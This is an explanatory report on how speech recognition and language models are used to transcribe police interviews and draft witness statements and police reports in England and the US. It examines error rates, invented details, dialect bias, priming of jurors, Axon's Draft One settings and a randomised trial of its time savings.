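# Safeguards for language models in police interviews and evidence gathering

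## How an account becomes evidence, and where language models enter

Police officers interview victims, witnesses and suspects, record incidents on body-worn cameras, and turn what they heard and saw into the reports, statements and summaries that prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges work from. In the last few years, police forces have begun to use language models for part of this writing. These are systems, trained on large amounts of text, that produce new text in response to an input. Some tools transcribe interviews. Others draft a police report from body-camera audio, or write up a witness's account for the witness to sign. Researchers have also tested chatbots that question witnesses directly.

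Police forces want to reduce the time officers spend writing reports. One survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* found that 62% of officers spend more than two hours a day on reports, and 14% more than four. But most of the people who act on these reports never saw the incident, so an error can pass through much of a criminal case before it reaches anyone who could correct it.

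### One robbery, from the street to the court

In an invented case, a man takes a phone from the hand of a woman, Anna, outside a railway station in an English town and runs. Twenty minutes later, officers stop a man, Lee, a few streets away. Lee does not have the phone. In a recorded interview, Anna tells an officer, "He might have pushed me, I'm not sure, it was so quick."

The push matters because in English law theft becomes robbery when the thief uses force, or the fear of it, to steal. The maximum sentence is seven years for theft and life for robbery. Suppose that Anna's words become "He pushed me" somewhere between the interview and the court.

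An account could lose its expressions of doubt when it is transcribed. Speech recognition software might miss "might have" or "I'm not sure" under the noise of a passing train. The investigating officer works from the transcript because reading is faster than listening, and nothing on the page shows that the recording needs checking. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues) reports on a November 2025 workshop where police, officials, companies and academics tried out such tools. One participant remarked that 95% accuracy sounds good, but that the other 5% could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". At that rate, a 3,000-word interview contains 150 wrong words, though these would do no harm if they were all fillers such as "um" and "ah".

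The next step is the witness statement, which Anna signs, usually on a form called the MG11. An American case would depend more on the police report, the officer's own written account of the incident. Prosecutors read that report when they decide on charges, and the officer rereads it before testifying, often months or years later, to get the details right. Insurers and misconduct investigators also use it, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, and so do the people who compile crime statistics. If the report includes a push by mistake, the officer may testify at trial to remembering it.

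The police then build a case file, which includes a summary of the evidence on a form called the MG5. A detective who takes over the investigation may start from a summary and read little else. Another workshop participant told Ogbonna and colleagues that if an error remains after the handover, it "is just going to persist".

The next step is the charging decision, which Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) describe for England and Wales in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*. The police can charge less serious offences, and the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor, decides on more serious ones. A prosecutor first asks whether the evidence that a court could hear and trust makes a conviction a realistic prospect, and then whether the public interest requires a prosecution. If Anna's account reads "might have pushed me", and only Lee's presence nearby connects him to the theft,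 the prosecutor might well drop the case. Changing the wording to "He pushed me" doesn't help identify Lee, but it makes the offence robbery and makes Anna sound like a much surer witness than she is.

Lee's lawyer now reads the evidence and advises him on whether to plead guilty. Most defendants plead guilty. Calder and colleagues quote official figures of 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court. After a guilty plea, nobody cross-examines Anna. The prosecutor may rely on the case summary when addressing the sentencing judge, so the push can lengthen the sentence. It can also pass from there into the risk assessments that help decide a prisoner's security category and parole.

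If Lee pleads not guilty, the error may help him instead. Anna says in the witness box that he might have pushed her. The defence barrister holds up her signed statement, which has no "might" in it, and asks which version is true. She is being honest but looks unreliable, and a jury may acquit a man who did take the phone. A robbery goes to the Crown Court, where the judge rules on the law and the jury on the facts. But over 90% of criminal cases end in the magistrates' courts, where the same people decide both, so magistrates who exclude a flawed sentence in a statement have already read it.

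### Four things that look alike

By the trial, Anna's case contains several versions of the same moment, and lawyers and software vendors tend to call any of them "what she said".

- The recording holds her voice, with the hesitation and the train. It is the best evidence of what she said. It is no proof that she was right, and a camera misses whatever happened behind it.
- The transcript is a written rendering of the recording. A machine transcript is what speech recognition produces before a person corrects it, and anyone with the recording can check it word by word.
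- The summary or draft is a new composition. Someone or something has chosen what to keep, put it in order and supplied the connecting words. An AI draft is a first version that a language model wrote. A draft can depart from the recording without containing a single misheard word.
- Her own account is what Anna herself remembers and is prepared to stand behind. Nobody can inspect it directly. It can also change: if she reads "He pushed me" in a fluent statement and signs it, she may come to remember a push.

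The last two are the easiest to confuse, because signing a draft legally makes it the signer's account. This applies to officers too. A police report should record what the officer perceived, including things no microphone picks up, such as why the officer felt afraid. When software drafts the report directly from the camera's audio, the officer reads that version before writing their own. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the effect on officers' memory as one reason to keep the technology out of report writing altogether.

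### What the software does

Speech recognition estimates which words best fit a stretch of sound. Many systems also work out who spoke when, a step called diarisation, and an error there can attribute a suspect's words to an officer. Some developers then use a language model to tidy up the transcript. Calder and colleagues warn that this can add more errors than it removes if nobody has adapted the model to the task.

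A language model writes a word, or a piece of a word, at a time. From the input and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word, takes one, adds it to the text and repeats. For an input *x* and a draft of words *w₁, w₂, … wₙ*, the probability of the whole draft is

P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, … wₙ₋₁).

No term in that product measures whether the draft describes the robbery accurately. The probabilities depend on Anna's transcript and on patterns in all the text the model learned from. Developers train their models to keep to the source, and the models mostly do. Where the source has little detail, a model can fill the gap with something typical. Content that nothing in the source supports is called a hallucination.

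In known examples, software has added details that were missing from the original account. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave report-writing software an assault case in which the victim did not go to a medical facility, with no reason stated. The draft said the victim had refused transport, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Refusal is a common reason, but inventing it is damaging because it suggests that the injuries were slight. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a tool added to a witness statement that a woman was of "average height and brown hair", though nobody in the interview had described her. If a tool added a similar line to Anna's statement and Lee had brown hair, it would supply the identification evidence that the case lacked.

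The same procedure explains why one input can give different outputs. Suppose that after "The man then" a model gives "grabbed" a probability of 0.6 and "pushed" 0.2. Most tools pick the next word at random in proportion to these probabilities, which keeps the prose from becoming repetitive. Over many runs on the same transcript, about one draft in five will contain a push. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so that draft may go on to say that Anna stumbled. An engineer can reduce the randomness, but a vendor's update can still change the output, and the old version may be gone by the time of a trial. Running the tool again will not reliably show what the officer saw on the screen that night. Calder and colleagues conclude that the reliability of such a tool has to be assessed statistically, and that repeating one run cannot establish it.

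### Fifteen tasks and seventeen risks

Drafting statements is only one possible use of language models. Calder and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, list 15 policing tasks that the models could take on within five years. Police forces are already trying out several of them. One of the 15 is a policy adviser that officers can consult on a handheld device. Five belong to intelligence work: summarising documents, charts and video, searching video, and redacting files. Eight belong to the investigation itself, where a model might transcribe or translate an interview, suggest questions, write the statement, extract keywords, find where statements corroborate each other, fill in a risk assessment, or list the "points to prove" that a statement has not yet covered. The last task is producing the case report for the charging decision.

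Even an accurate points-to-prove tool can change the evidence through the questions it prompts. In Anna's case, the tool would correctly report that her statement does not establish force, and the officer would then go back and ask her about the push.

Against these tasks the same paper sets 17 risks in four groups. The right-hand column applies them to the robbery.

| Group | Risks | In Anna's case |
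|---|---|---|
| Outputs (7) | Omissions and additions; inaccuracy; outdated data; style; misread dialect or idiom; social and cultural bias; uncertain status of drafts | "I'm not sure" drops out of the statement |
| Inputs (3) | Wording of prompts; attacks through prompts; leaks to third parties | An officer asks for a statement that brings out the force used |
| Evaluation (2) | No agreed right answer; no agreed tests | Reviewers disagree on whether a good summary must mention her doubt |
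| Systems engineering (5) | Reliability; version and settings; supplier; chains of tools; expert witnesses | Nobody can explain in court how the tool made the draft |

One test, called case progression, links the items on the list. The test is whether a case goes forward when it should stop, or stops when it should go forward. The central example is a false detail added to a witness statement. In a weak case, it may lead to a charge where there would otherwise have been no further action. In a strong case, the defence may find it and use it to discredit a truthful witness. Even if the error is corrected in time, the faulty draft should go on the list of unused material that the defence sees, and a barrister can suggest that the witness first told a different story. A model can also do damage without adding anything false. If two officers run their notes through the same tool, their statements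 may come out nearly identical, which looks like collusion.

Errors that ruin a sound case are probably easier to notice than errors that strengthen a weak one, because they usually emerge in open court after a lawyer has looked for them. If an error strengthens a weak case and the defendant pleads guilty, nobody may ever compare the statement with the recording. A count of errors found in court would therefore miss many of this second kind.

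An error half a sentence long can be material, meaning that it could affect a decision to arrest, charge, plead, convict or sentence. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a paper critical of the technology, gives the examples of a weapon that was not there, a misstated intention and invented dialogue.

Calder and colleagues illustrate their risks with 42 examples of how harm could arise, but the examples do not show how often it does. Most are hypothetical. They say little about benefits, though they concede that officers also leave things out when working without software, and that a video search that misses some frames may still be better than having footage nobody has time to watch.

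A few of the dangers have already occurred. In 2025 the authorities banned fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, partly on faulty intelligence. West Midlands Police's chief constable later wrote that an erroneous result about a match against West Ham had come from Microsoft Copilot, not from a Google search as the force had believed. The instructions given to a model can also be the problem. According to *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), a Derbyshire detective allegedly told a chatbot to maximise the effect of victims' impact statements and to write briefings that would get prosecutors to authorise charges. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. If the allegation is true, the model did what the detective asked, and no test of its accuracy would have caught the problem.

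### How widely police use these tools

There is a decent map of AI tools in the criminal process in England and Wales. Taka (2025) describes its method, which sorts the tools by the stage where they operate and examines each from a legal and a technical side. The finished version, announced in Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), covers 70 tools, more than half of them from commercial vendors. Only 27 were live and about 34 were in trials or pilots, so campaigners, Cardoso among them, overstate the finding when they cite "over 70 AI tools in use". The 70 also include tools for facial recognition and crime prediction, and some for prisons and probation. A more useful figure, from Statewatch's *England and Wales*, is that 28 of the tools (40%) use generative AI for at least one task. The true total is likely to be higher, since policing is decentralised and the researchers will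 have missed some tools.

Police use of AI will also grow. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools across all forces (Science & Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). Ministers want every force to use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027. They also plan a national register of police AI, though Statewatch doubts it will be complete.

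The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and each decides for itself whether to use AI. The available figures on adoption come mostly from vendors. *AI Writes the Police Report*, a blog post by rawveg, repeats figures from Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, that roughly 600 police departments have used its report-writing tool, Draft One, for 600,000 reports. If that is right, about 3% of agencies have this one product. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* states that more than 500 agencies use a different product, Axon Assistant, which translates conversations and answers policy questions as well as producing reports, but the company does not say how many of them are American. In PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), a vendor survey of 1,975 public safety workers, 22.8% had used AI to support operations, but the sample included firefighters and emergency dispatchers,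 and the question covered much more than report writing.

News coverage is consistent with low but rising use. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that departments from California to Hawaii are piloting tools that turn camera audio into narratives, and *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of users in that state. All these figures, like any vendor's customer count, leave out officers who paste their notes into a free public chatbot. The Federation of American Scientists says some officers already do this.

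## Machine transcripts of interviews and camera audio

Most tools that draft police reports from body-camera audio, or statements from interviews, must first transcribe the recording with speech recognition because the language model works from text.

Police forces have a practical reason to automate transcription. In London's Metropolitan Police, a typist needs about a day to transcribe 30 minutes of interview, according to officers who gave evidence in the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025). Most of the typists have worked there for more than 15 years, and replacements are hard to recruit, partly because vetting can take a year.

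### From sound to text

If the microphone misses a word, no later step can recover it, though the transcription software may well put a guess in its place. An interview room has fixed equipment and few speakers, and everybody present knows they are being recorded. A body camera is worn by the officer, so it can pick up the officer clearly and a witness across the road badly. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Axon, lists vehicles, bystanders and radio chatter among the sounds that interfere.

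The software then cuts the recording into short stretches and separates speech from silence and noise, a step at which a quiet answer can be lost. *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (Harrington, 2023) describes an extreme test by another researcher, Loakes, who tried two services on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal. One service labelled instruments as speech and many stretches of speech as "non-human noise". The other produced only the words "yes", "yeah" and "okay".

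Next comes recognition itself. In the classic design, the software looks for the string of words *W* that best explains the sound *A*, which means the string with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability of that sound if someone had spoken those words. The second is how likely the words are in ordinary language, regardless of the sound. This second factor helps recover words partly masked by noise, but it also makes the transcript of unusual speech more like ordinary speech. Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to the Lords inquiry, gives the example of a speaker who said, "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The software produced "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." In a recording from a noisy pub, "dragon curry" was transcribed as "drug coverage".

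Diarisation, the labelling of speakers, goes wrong mainly when people talk at once. Harrington has found machine transcripts that omitted whole passages of overlapping speech, and the sentences next to them, although a human listener could hear them easily. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the related error of attributing part of one person's speech to another. Suppose the officer interviewing Lee, the suspect in the invented robbery, says "So you pushed her" and Lee starts talking over the last word. If the transcript attributes the officer's words to Lee, the question becomes a confession even though every word is transcribed correctly.

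Tidying the transcript with a language model, the optional last step, can hide earlier errors as well as add new ones. One system transcribed a Yorkshire speaker's "it's a bit cut and chop with staff" as "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff". A reader would notice such an obvious error and check the recording. A language model might turn it into a sensible sentence about something else, and the reader would then have no reason to check.

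Calder and colleagues warn that the safeguards built into language models may also remove swear words from a transcript, translation or summary. Removing them makes a threat sound milder. The exact words can matter a great deal, for instance when a court has to decide what a suspect said on arrest.

### What an error rate leaves out

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A person writes out a correct transcript of *N* words. Software lines it up with the machine transcript and counts the substitutions (*S*, a wrong word), deletions (*D*, a missing word) and insertions (*I*, an extra word):

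WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose that Lee gives a 200-word answer that includes "I did not push her", and the machine transcript's only error is that it omits "not". Then *S* = 0, *D* = 1 and *I* = 0, so the rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. That would be an outstanding score for any system, but the transcript now contains a false confession, "I did push her". If the software had dropped ten "ums" instead, the rate would be 5%, but the omissions would do no harm. The formula also doesn't count words attributed to the wrong speaker, so the rate would be zero if the only error were putting the officer's "you pushed her" under Lee's name.

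So a study of police audio has to look at which words go wrong. Harrington's 2023 study used mock interviews in which volunteers played a suspected drug trafficker. Two of the speakers had a standard southern English accent and two came from West Yorkshire. Harrington took eight short utterances from each, made a second copy of every clip with background noise, and ran all 64 through commercial systems from Amazon, Google and Rev. Amazon's was the most accurate:

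| Accent and audio | Word error rate | Deletions | Substitutions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, clean | 13.9% | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Southern, noisy | 15.4% | 26 | 14 | 0 |
| West Yorkshire, clean | 19.2% | 13 | 33 | 1 |
| West Yorkshire, noisy | 26.4% | 16 | 46 | 3 |

With only four speakers, the difference in error rate between the accents was not statistically significant, but the kinds of error differed. For the southern speakers, Amazon's system mostly left out small words, many of them "um" or "uh". For the Yorkshire speakers, it mostly replaced words with wrong ones, such as "airport" for "haircut". A wrong word usually does more harm in a criminal case than a missing filler, because it adds something to the evidence that the speaker didn't say.

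The test was also easier than real life, because Harrington left out false starts and nearly all names, and each clip had one speaker. Google's error rate still stayed above 30%. An earlier experiment by Gaur and colleagues, which Harrington cites, found that at about that error rate, people work faster if they type the whole transcript themselves. People correcting the machine's transcript noticed that it was hindering them only when the error rate reached about 45%.

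Harrington concluded that Amazon's output could serve as a first draft for a human to correct, since most of its errors were easy to spot from context. Pronoun errors were an exception. One speaker's "I might have known them" became "I might have known him", which in an investigation could reduce a group of suspects to one man.

Newer software makes fewer errors, but many of them are harder to notice. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley tested CrisperWhisper, a system designed for verbatim transcripts, on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English, using up to five minutes of each. The error rate was 10.3%, and around 60% of the errors were substitutions of one word for another. The researchers judged that 32.4% of the substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense in the sentence.

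At those rates, a 3,000-word interview would contain about 309 errors. Of these, 185 would be substitutions, and about 60 of the substitutions would change the meaning while still reading sensibly. A reader without the recording cannot find those 60, though perhaps none of them concerns anything a court needs to decide.

### Invented passages

Speech recognition can also produce sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), a study of OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper, found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcribed audio segments. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. They were more common for people whose speech contained long pauses. Whisper generates its transcript piece by piece from the audio and the text it has already produced. During a silence the audio provides little information,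 so Whisper may continue the earlier text with something plausible.

That 1% describes software from 2023 and can't be used to estimate the rate in a current product. The problem persists, though. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall told the Lords in September 2025 that small trials by the Metropolitan Police had produced transcripts that added a third person to a conversation between two. He gave no figure for how often this happened. The finding about pauses is especially worrying for police work because frightened or grieving witnesses pause a lot, as do suspects deciding whether to answer.

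### Accents, dialects and individual voices

Markl (2022) had 102 teenagers from cities in Britain and Ireland read the same story aloud, and compared Amazon's and Google's transcripts. Amazon's system did best on speakers from Cambridge and significantly worse on those from Newcastle, Bradford, Liverpool and Belfast. Newcastle speech is still a problem for current software. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) classifies more than 3,000 errors that a leading commercial system made on spontaneous speech from the area.

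The American evidence shows a similar gap. Georgia Tech reports that three models, including Whisper, were all significantly more accurate for Standard American English than for any of the minority dialects tested. They were least accurate for Spanglish and Chicano English. Men from minority groups had the least accurate transcripts.

Many of these errors come from differences in vowels. A Yorkshire speaker pronounces "bus" with the vowel that a southerner uses in "books", and Rev's system transcribed it as "books". If the developers trained the software mostly on southern speech, it outputs the closest southern word. Training on more dialects can reduce the problem, but a system that handles an accent well can still fail on one person. In another of Harrington's studies, Whisper got almost a third of the words wrong for a man who mumbled.

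An accurate transcript can still be ambiguous. Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson gave the Lords the example of a suspect who says "I didn't do nothing", which in parts of London is a denial. An interviewer can ask the suspect what he meant, but a clean-up model that corrects the grammar has to pick one meaning, and it may leave no record of having done so.

### Translation

Machine translation can add its own errors to those already in the transcript, and it presents both in fluent English. Calder and colleagues expect problems with idiom and dialect, and warn that software may soften or rephrase offensive language. They base this on general research on translation and have no error rate for police interviews. In a letter, a government whip in the House of Lords mentions translation among the government's plans for police AI and promises rigorous testing before use (Katz, 2026).

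Accredited interpreters also make mistakes, but they can ask what a speaker meant, point out that a word has two senses, and explain their translation later in court. Under the code of practice for police questioning in England and Wales, the interpreter writes down a person's statement in its original language, the person signs it, and an official English translation follows, which can be checked against the signed version. European Union law requires interpretation for suspects to be good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings.

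If an officer relies on a translation app, the speaker may approve an English text that they cannot read. Translating it back with the same app is a weak check, since the app may make the same error in reverse. Machine translation seems defensible for finding out at the roadside whether someone needs an ambulance. It is a poor substitute for an interpreter when the account may become evidence, unless the police keep a recording of the original speech and a qualified person checks the translation against it.

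### The transcripts that police already have

A fair test compares the software with the transcripts police already use, which are also imperfect. In England and Wales, civilian typists produce the official transcript, known as the record of taped interview. *For the Record* (Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues, 2023), a project led from Aston University, compared 25 suspect interviews and four witness interviews from one force with their official transcripts. It also surveyed the force's nine transcribers and ran discussion groups with transcribers and interviewers.

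The typists took great care, but nobody had trained them in transcription, and the force had no established procedure for checking their work. Where they wrote out the speech in full, they got most of the words right, but at least two errors affected important evidence. One transcript contained "he met someone knew", which could mean that the man met someone he knew or someone new. A row of dots could stand for silence, an interruption, two people talking at once, or a switch from summary to full text.

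The typists also summarised much of what they heard, so people without legal training were deciding what mattered in a criminal case. Layout alone could mislead readers. One suspect, who had no memory of the act, said he would admit it if there was enough evidence. The transcriber put his last words, "yeah I've done it", in their own box, separate from that condition.

The best argument for software that writes out everything is that it would remove the need to summarise. It would also treat silences consistently, whereas three typists in earlier research by Haworth wrote "no response", "no audible reply" and "defendant remained silent". But software can make mistakes that typists rarely make, such as writing "airport" for "haircut". Kempshall's colleagues received machine transcripts much sooner than typed ones, but found more errors in them. Whether the software saves time overall depends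 on how long the corrections take, and Kempshall did not give a figure.

### Which forces use it

James Tompkinson, one of the Aston researchers, knew of five forces in England and Wales that had started to use automated transcription by September 2025. At the Metropolitan Police, the line between using it and not using it was unclear. Specialist crime officers were informally testing full machine transcripts. Elsewhere in the force, officers could not use machine output for the formal interview record, which was prepared only after a charge, but nothing stopped them from using it to write the summary that a prosecutor reads before deciding on charges.

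Greater Manchester Police looked at the technology and decided against using it for formal transcripts, citing a high error rate and the region's accents. In February 2026, Cleveland Police (2026) said in response to a freedom of information request that it does not use AI to transcribe witness statements. The Police Service of Northern Ireland gave the same answer in its response, *AI Generated Witness Statements* (PSNI, 2026). Neither request covered suspect interviews.

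Such answers may also miss casual use. Several forces told Harrington's team that they were exploring speech recognition for body-camera footage and emergency calls, and some evidence storage systems now offer a transcript with one click. In the United States, the software often comes as part of a report-writing product. Axon's system was on trial with 326 agencies when Kulkarni and colleagues described it. They published scores for the finished reports, but no error rate for the transcripts on which the reports were based.

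*UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported that forces in England and Wales had paused the use of AI for court statements. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026) said the pause covered "some uses" of generative AI but did not mention transcription. A force may therefore be unsure whether it can still use a machine transcript to prepare a statement that an officer then writes by hand.

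### When the transcript is "only an aid"

Lawyers often answer worries about transcripts by pointing out that the recording is the evidence and the transcript is only an aid to following it. This works if the recording is clear enough for a juror to hear the mistake. But suppose an officer's camera records Lee muttering beside a busy road as the police stop him. He says "I'm just here", the machine transcribes it as "I pushed her", and a juror may not be able to hear the mistake over the traffic.

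People make sense of speech by combining the sound with what they expect to hear, and they rely more on expectation as the sound gets worse. A transcript creates a very strong expectation, an effect called priming. A juror who has read "I pushed her" may well hear Lee say it clearly and take that as proof that the transcript is right. Harrington points out that the usual defence of giving jurors a transcript is circular. The court provides it because jurors can't make out the recording, then expects them to use the recording to judge the transcript.

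Priming affects professionals too. In one case that Harrington reports, police officers believed a recording was of people discussing quantities of drugs, but an independent expert found that the speakers were talking about how much weight they could lift in the gym. Priming can happen even when the recording is good. Harrington's group gave people a machine transcript with the audio and asked them to correct the errors. Where the speaker had said "But yeah, no", the transcript had "Yeah I know", and only 40% of participants corrected it.

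Giving the jury two rival transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because listeners may stick with whichever they read first, and that will often be the prosecution's. Withholding transcripts altogether doesn't work either, because jurors sometimes need them. Lord Bradley, a member of the House of Lords Public Services Committee, had sat on a jury that could not hear a child's video evidence until the court had it typed out. Helen Fraser, a specialist in forensic transcription, told an earlier session of the committee that a reliable transcript helps listeners as subtitles do. Somebody therefore has to establish that a transcript is reliable before the people deciding the case read it.

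### Recordings, timestamps, flags and second listeners

The most important safeguard is to keep the recording and use it. In courts in England and Wales, a prosecutor and a police officer commonly read extracts from the transcript aloud instead, with one of them playing the suspect, although Kate Haworth, who led the Aston project, found no rule in the police codes that even requires a transcript. Kempshall would rather play the recording with the transcript beside it. His officers can cut a four-hour interview down to ten minutes of key clips.

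Superintendent Mark Kenny of Greater Manchester Police reasonably objected that suspects are under stress and may look worse on video than on paper. The Aston experiments suggest the opposite, at least for audio. In the first, 30 people heard three minutes of a real murder suspect's interview and 30 others read a transcript. The readers found the man more nervous and less cooperative, and were less likely to think he was telling the truth. A second experiment with 250 people found the same. Both used a single suspect, so another voice might produce the opposite effect. But they show that even a transcript with the right words can change how believable somebody seems.

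A recording can be harder to understand over courtroom loudspeakers than it was for the transcriber, who had headphones and could replay it. Harrington recommends giving jurors good headphones and letting them listen again in the jury room.

Lawyers rely on transcripts because listening to recordings takes time. Haworth, a former barrister, recalled that the only time she received an interview recording before a trial, it was 45 minutes long and the trial began in 30 minutes. Timestamps linking each line of the transcript to its place in the audio would have helped, because they let a lawyer check a crucial sentence in seconds. These links are cheap, and any force that buys transcription software should insist on them. They don't stop the transcript from influencing what the lawyer hears, since the lawyer will normally have read the sentence before playing it.

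Amazon's and Google's services can attach a confidence score to each word, and software could highlight the words with low scores. This would probably catch some garbled passages, but it would miss the loss of "not" from "I did not push her", because only words the system has produced get a score. A fluent error may also score well because it is the sort of thing people say. It might work better to run a second system and mark the places where the two transcripts differ. When a Yorkshire speaker said "muddy", Amazon's system produced "moody" and the other two produced "much". A disagreement like that would send a checker back to the audio.

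The best check on a disputed passage is to have a second person listen without having seen the transcript or heard what the police suspect. Forensic speech experts already work roughly like this. They start with no information about the case, write several drafts, and learn relevant details only later. They can also conclude that a passage is unintelligible, which recognition software may not do. The work takes 60 to 100 times the length of an indistinct recording, so no force could do it for every interview. It is practical for Lee's three words by the road, even with the expert's preparation and report. However, the Forensic Science Regulator's code does not yet require these experts to prove that their methods work.

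A second listener helps only if someone disputes the passage. Lee is the person most likely to notice the error, so he and his lawyer need the recording, and time to listen to it, before he decides how to plead.

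## Police reports drafted by a language model

When a language model writes a police report from a machine transcript, it passes on the transcript's errors and can add new ones. The best-known product that works this way is Draft One, which Axon launched in April 2024. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the version that officers were using in May 2026.

### From audio to narrative

When an officer stops recording, the body camera uploads the audio and Axon's speech recognition software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer first picks one or more recordings. Draft One accepts any audio or video file that Axon's evidence system can play, not only body camera footage. The officer then enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words.

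The language model receives the transcript and detailed instructions from Axon on how to write a report. At launch the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, but Kulkarni and colleagues, most of whom work for Axon, designed the system so that the company can swap in other models. By default the draft is in the first person, so the software writes "I saw" and "I believed" on the officer's behalf before the officer has written anything.

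When the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model should leave a placeholder in square brackets, and the officer has to deal with every placeholder before submitting the report. This is sensible for gaps the model marks, but if the model fills a gap with a likely detail instead, there is no placeholder to warn the officer.

### What the software cannot see

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that Draft One uses only the spoken dialogue, not the video. The draft will therefore omit a bruise, a clenched fist or a smell of alcohol unless somebody mentions it.

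Axon therefore advises officers to talk more, describing what they see and explaining their decisions aloud. In noisy places, they should repeat what people tell them. Draft One supports only English, so officers speaking another language should translate aloud.

All of this probably makes the drafts more complete, but it also gives the officer's words more influence over the evidence. Suppose Anna, the robbery victim in the invented case, says "He might have pushed me" beside a busy road, and the officer repeats, "Okay, he pushed you." The officer's inaccurate version is now clearer on the recording than what Anna said. An officer who translates aloud is acting as the interpreter, and the draft will contain only the officer's version. Narrating also has an advantage, because it records what the officer noticed at the time, before talking to colleagues.

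### What an agency can configure

Each police agency chooses its own settings, so two departments with the same product can be using it quite differently. These are some of the defaults in Axon's guide:

| Setting | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts for felonies, the more serious US offences | Blocked | Allowed |
| Drafts for incidents with an arrest | Blocked | Allowed |
| Drafts from other officers' recordings | Blocked | Allowed for any recording the officer has permission to open |
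| Viewing the video, for a newly created type of user | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Keeping the original AI draft | Off | On |

The first two defaults would keep Draft One out of most cases where an error could send somebody to prison, including a robbery like Lee's. An agency can switch them off, and can also block any of 12 types of incident, such as domestic disputes or sexual offences. The block depends on what the officer enters, so an officer who is refused a draft for a felony can change the entry to a misdemeanour, a less serious offence, and try again. Axon's log records the change, but nobody will notice it there unless they check the log.

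Unless an administrator changes the default, a person in a newly created role can read the transcript and generate a report from it but cannot watch the recording. Most patrol officers can presumably watch their own footage, but an agency should check this setting before it tells officers to compare drafts with the video.

Agencies can also turn on prompts that force officers to edit a draft before submitting it.

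### What changed by 2026

The version that Kulkarni and colleagues described in 2025 did not use the incident type or the charge to write the draft. They wanted the draft to reflect only the evidence in the transcript, without conclusions about the suspect.

The 2026 version uses more sources. If an agency also uses Axon's own records system, the draft uses what the officer has already entered in the rest of the report, and Axon recommends filling in every field first. The newest feature analyses the transcript, suggests details that the officer might add, and adds the officer's answers to the narrative. The officer can also type or dictate notes and, if the agency allows it, generate a report from notes alone.

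These changes address the biggest weakness of the original design, which left out whatever the officer saw but did not say. They also make the report harder to check. A suggestion might remind an officer to mention a bruise, but it might equally prompt the officer about force when no witness had mentioned any, much as a points-to-prove tool would. Axon does not store the notes and logs only that the officer supplied some, so a defence lawyer who finds a sentence with no basis in the recording cannot tell whether it came from the officer or the model.

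### Rival products

Draft One's competitors include Truleo, which mainly analysed body-camera footage to check that officers behaved professionally. In 2024 the California broadcaster KQED reported that Truleo's report-writing program was similar to Draft One but less widely used. Fortune (2024) also named the startup Policereports.ai. Police in Heber City, Utah, tested a newer rival, Code Four, alongside Draft One.

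The products may differ in whether they use the video and in their hidden instructions, and both affect the evidence. In the research institute RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the data scientist Anthony Berghammer describes systems that split video into images and run object detection on them before a language model writes the report. Such a system could mention a knife that nobody talked about, but it could also mistake a phone for a knife. Each vendor also writes its own hidden instructions and treats them as a trade secret. A test of Draft One therefore can't establish how well Truleo or Code Four works.

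### Does it save time?

Axon first advertised Draft One with a testimonial from Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates. More recently, Axon has claimed that Draft One halves the time, for example in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

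Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the 82% claim in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. They published their analysis plan in advance and assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Officers in the Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video. The researchers timed 755 reports using the department's records system, which logged when officers opened and submitted each one.

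The researchers found no significant difference, but their planned analysis was very imprecise because a few reports had extremely long times. The estimated saving was 30 minutes per report, with a standard error of 40 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. When the researchers dropped the longest 5% of reports, the Draft One reports took 2.9 minutes longer on average, with a confidence interval from 4 minutes shorter to 10 minutes longer. The remaining reports in the comparison group took about 47 minutes. The trial's results are hard to reconcile with either an 82% cut, which would have saved 39 of those minutes, or a 50% cut, which would have saved 23.

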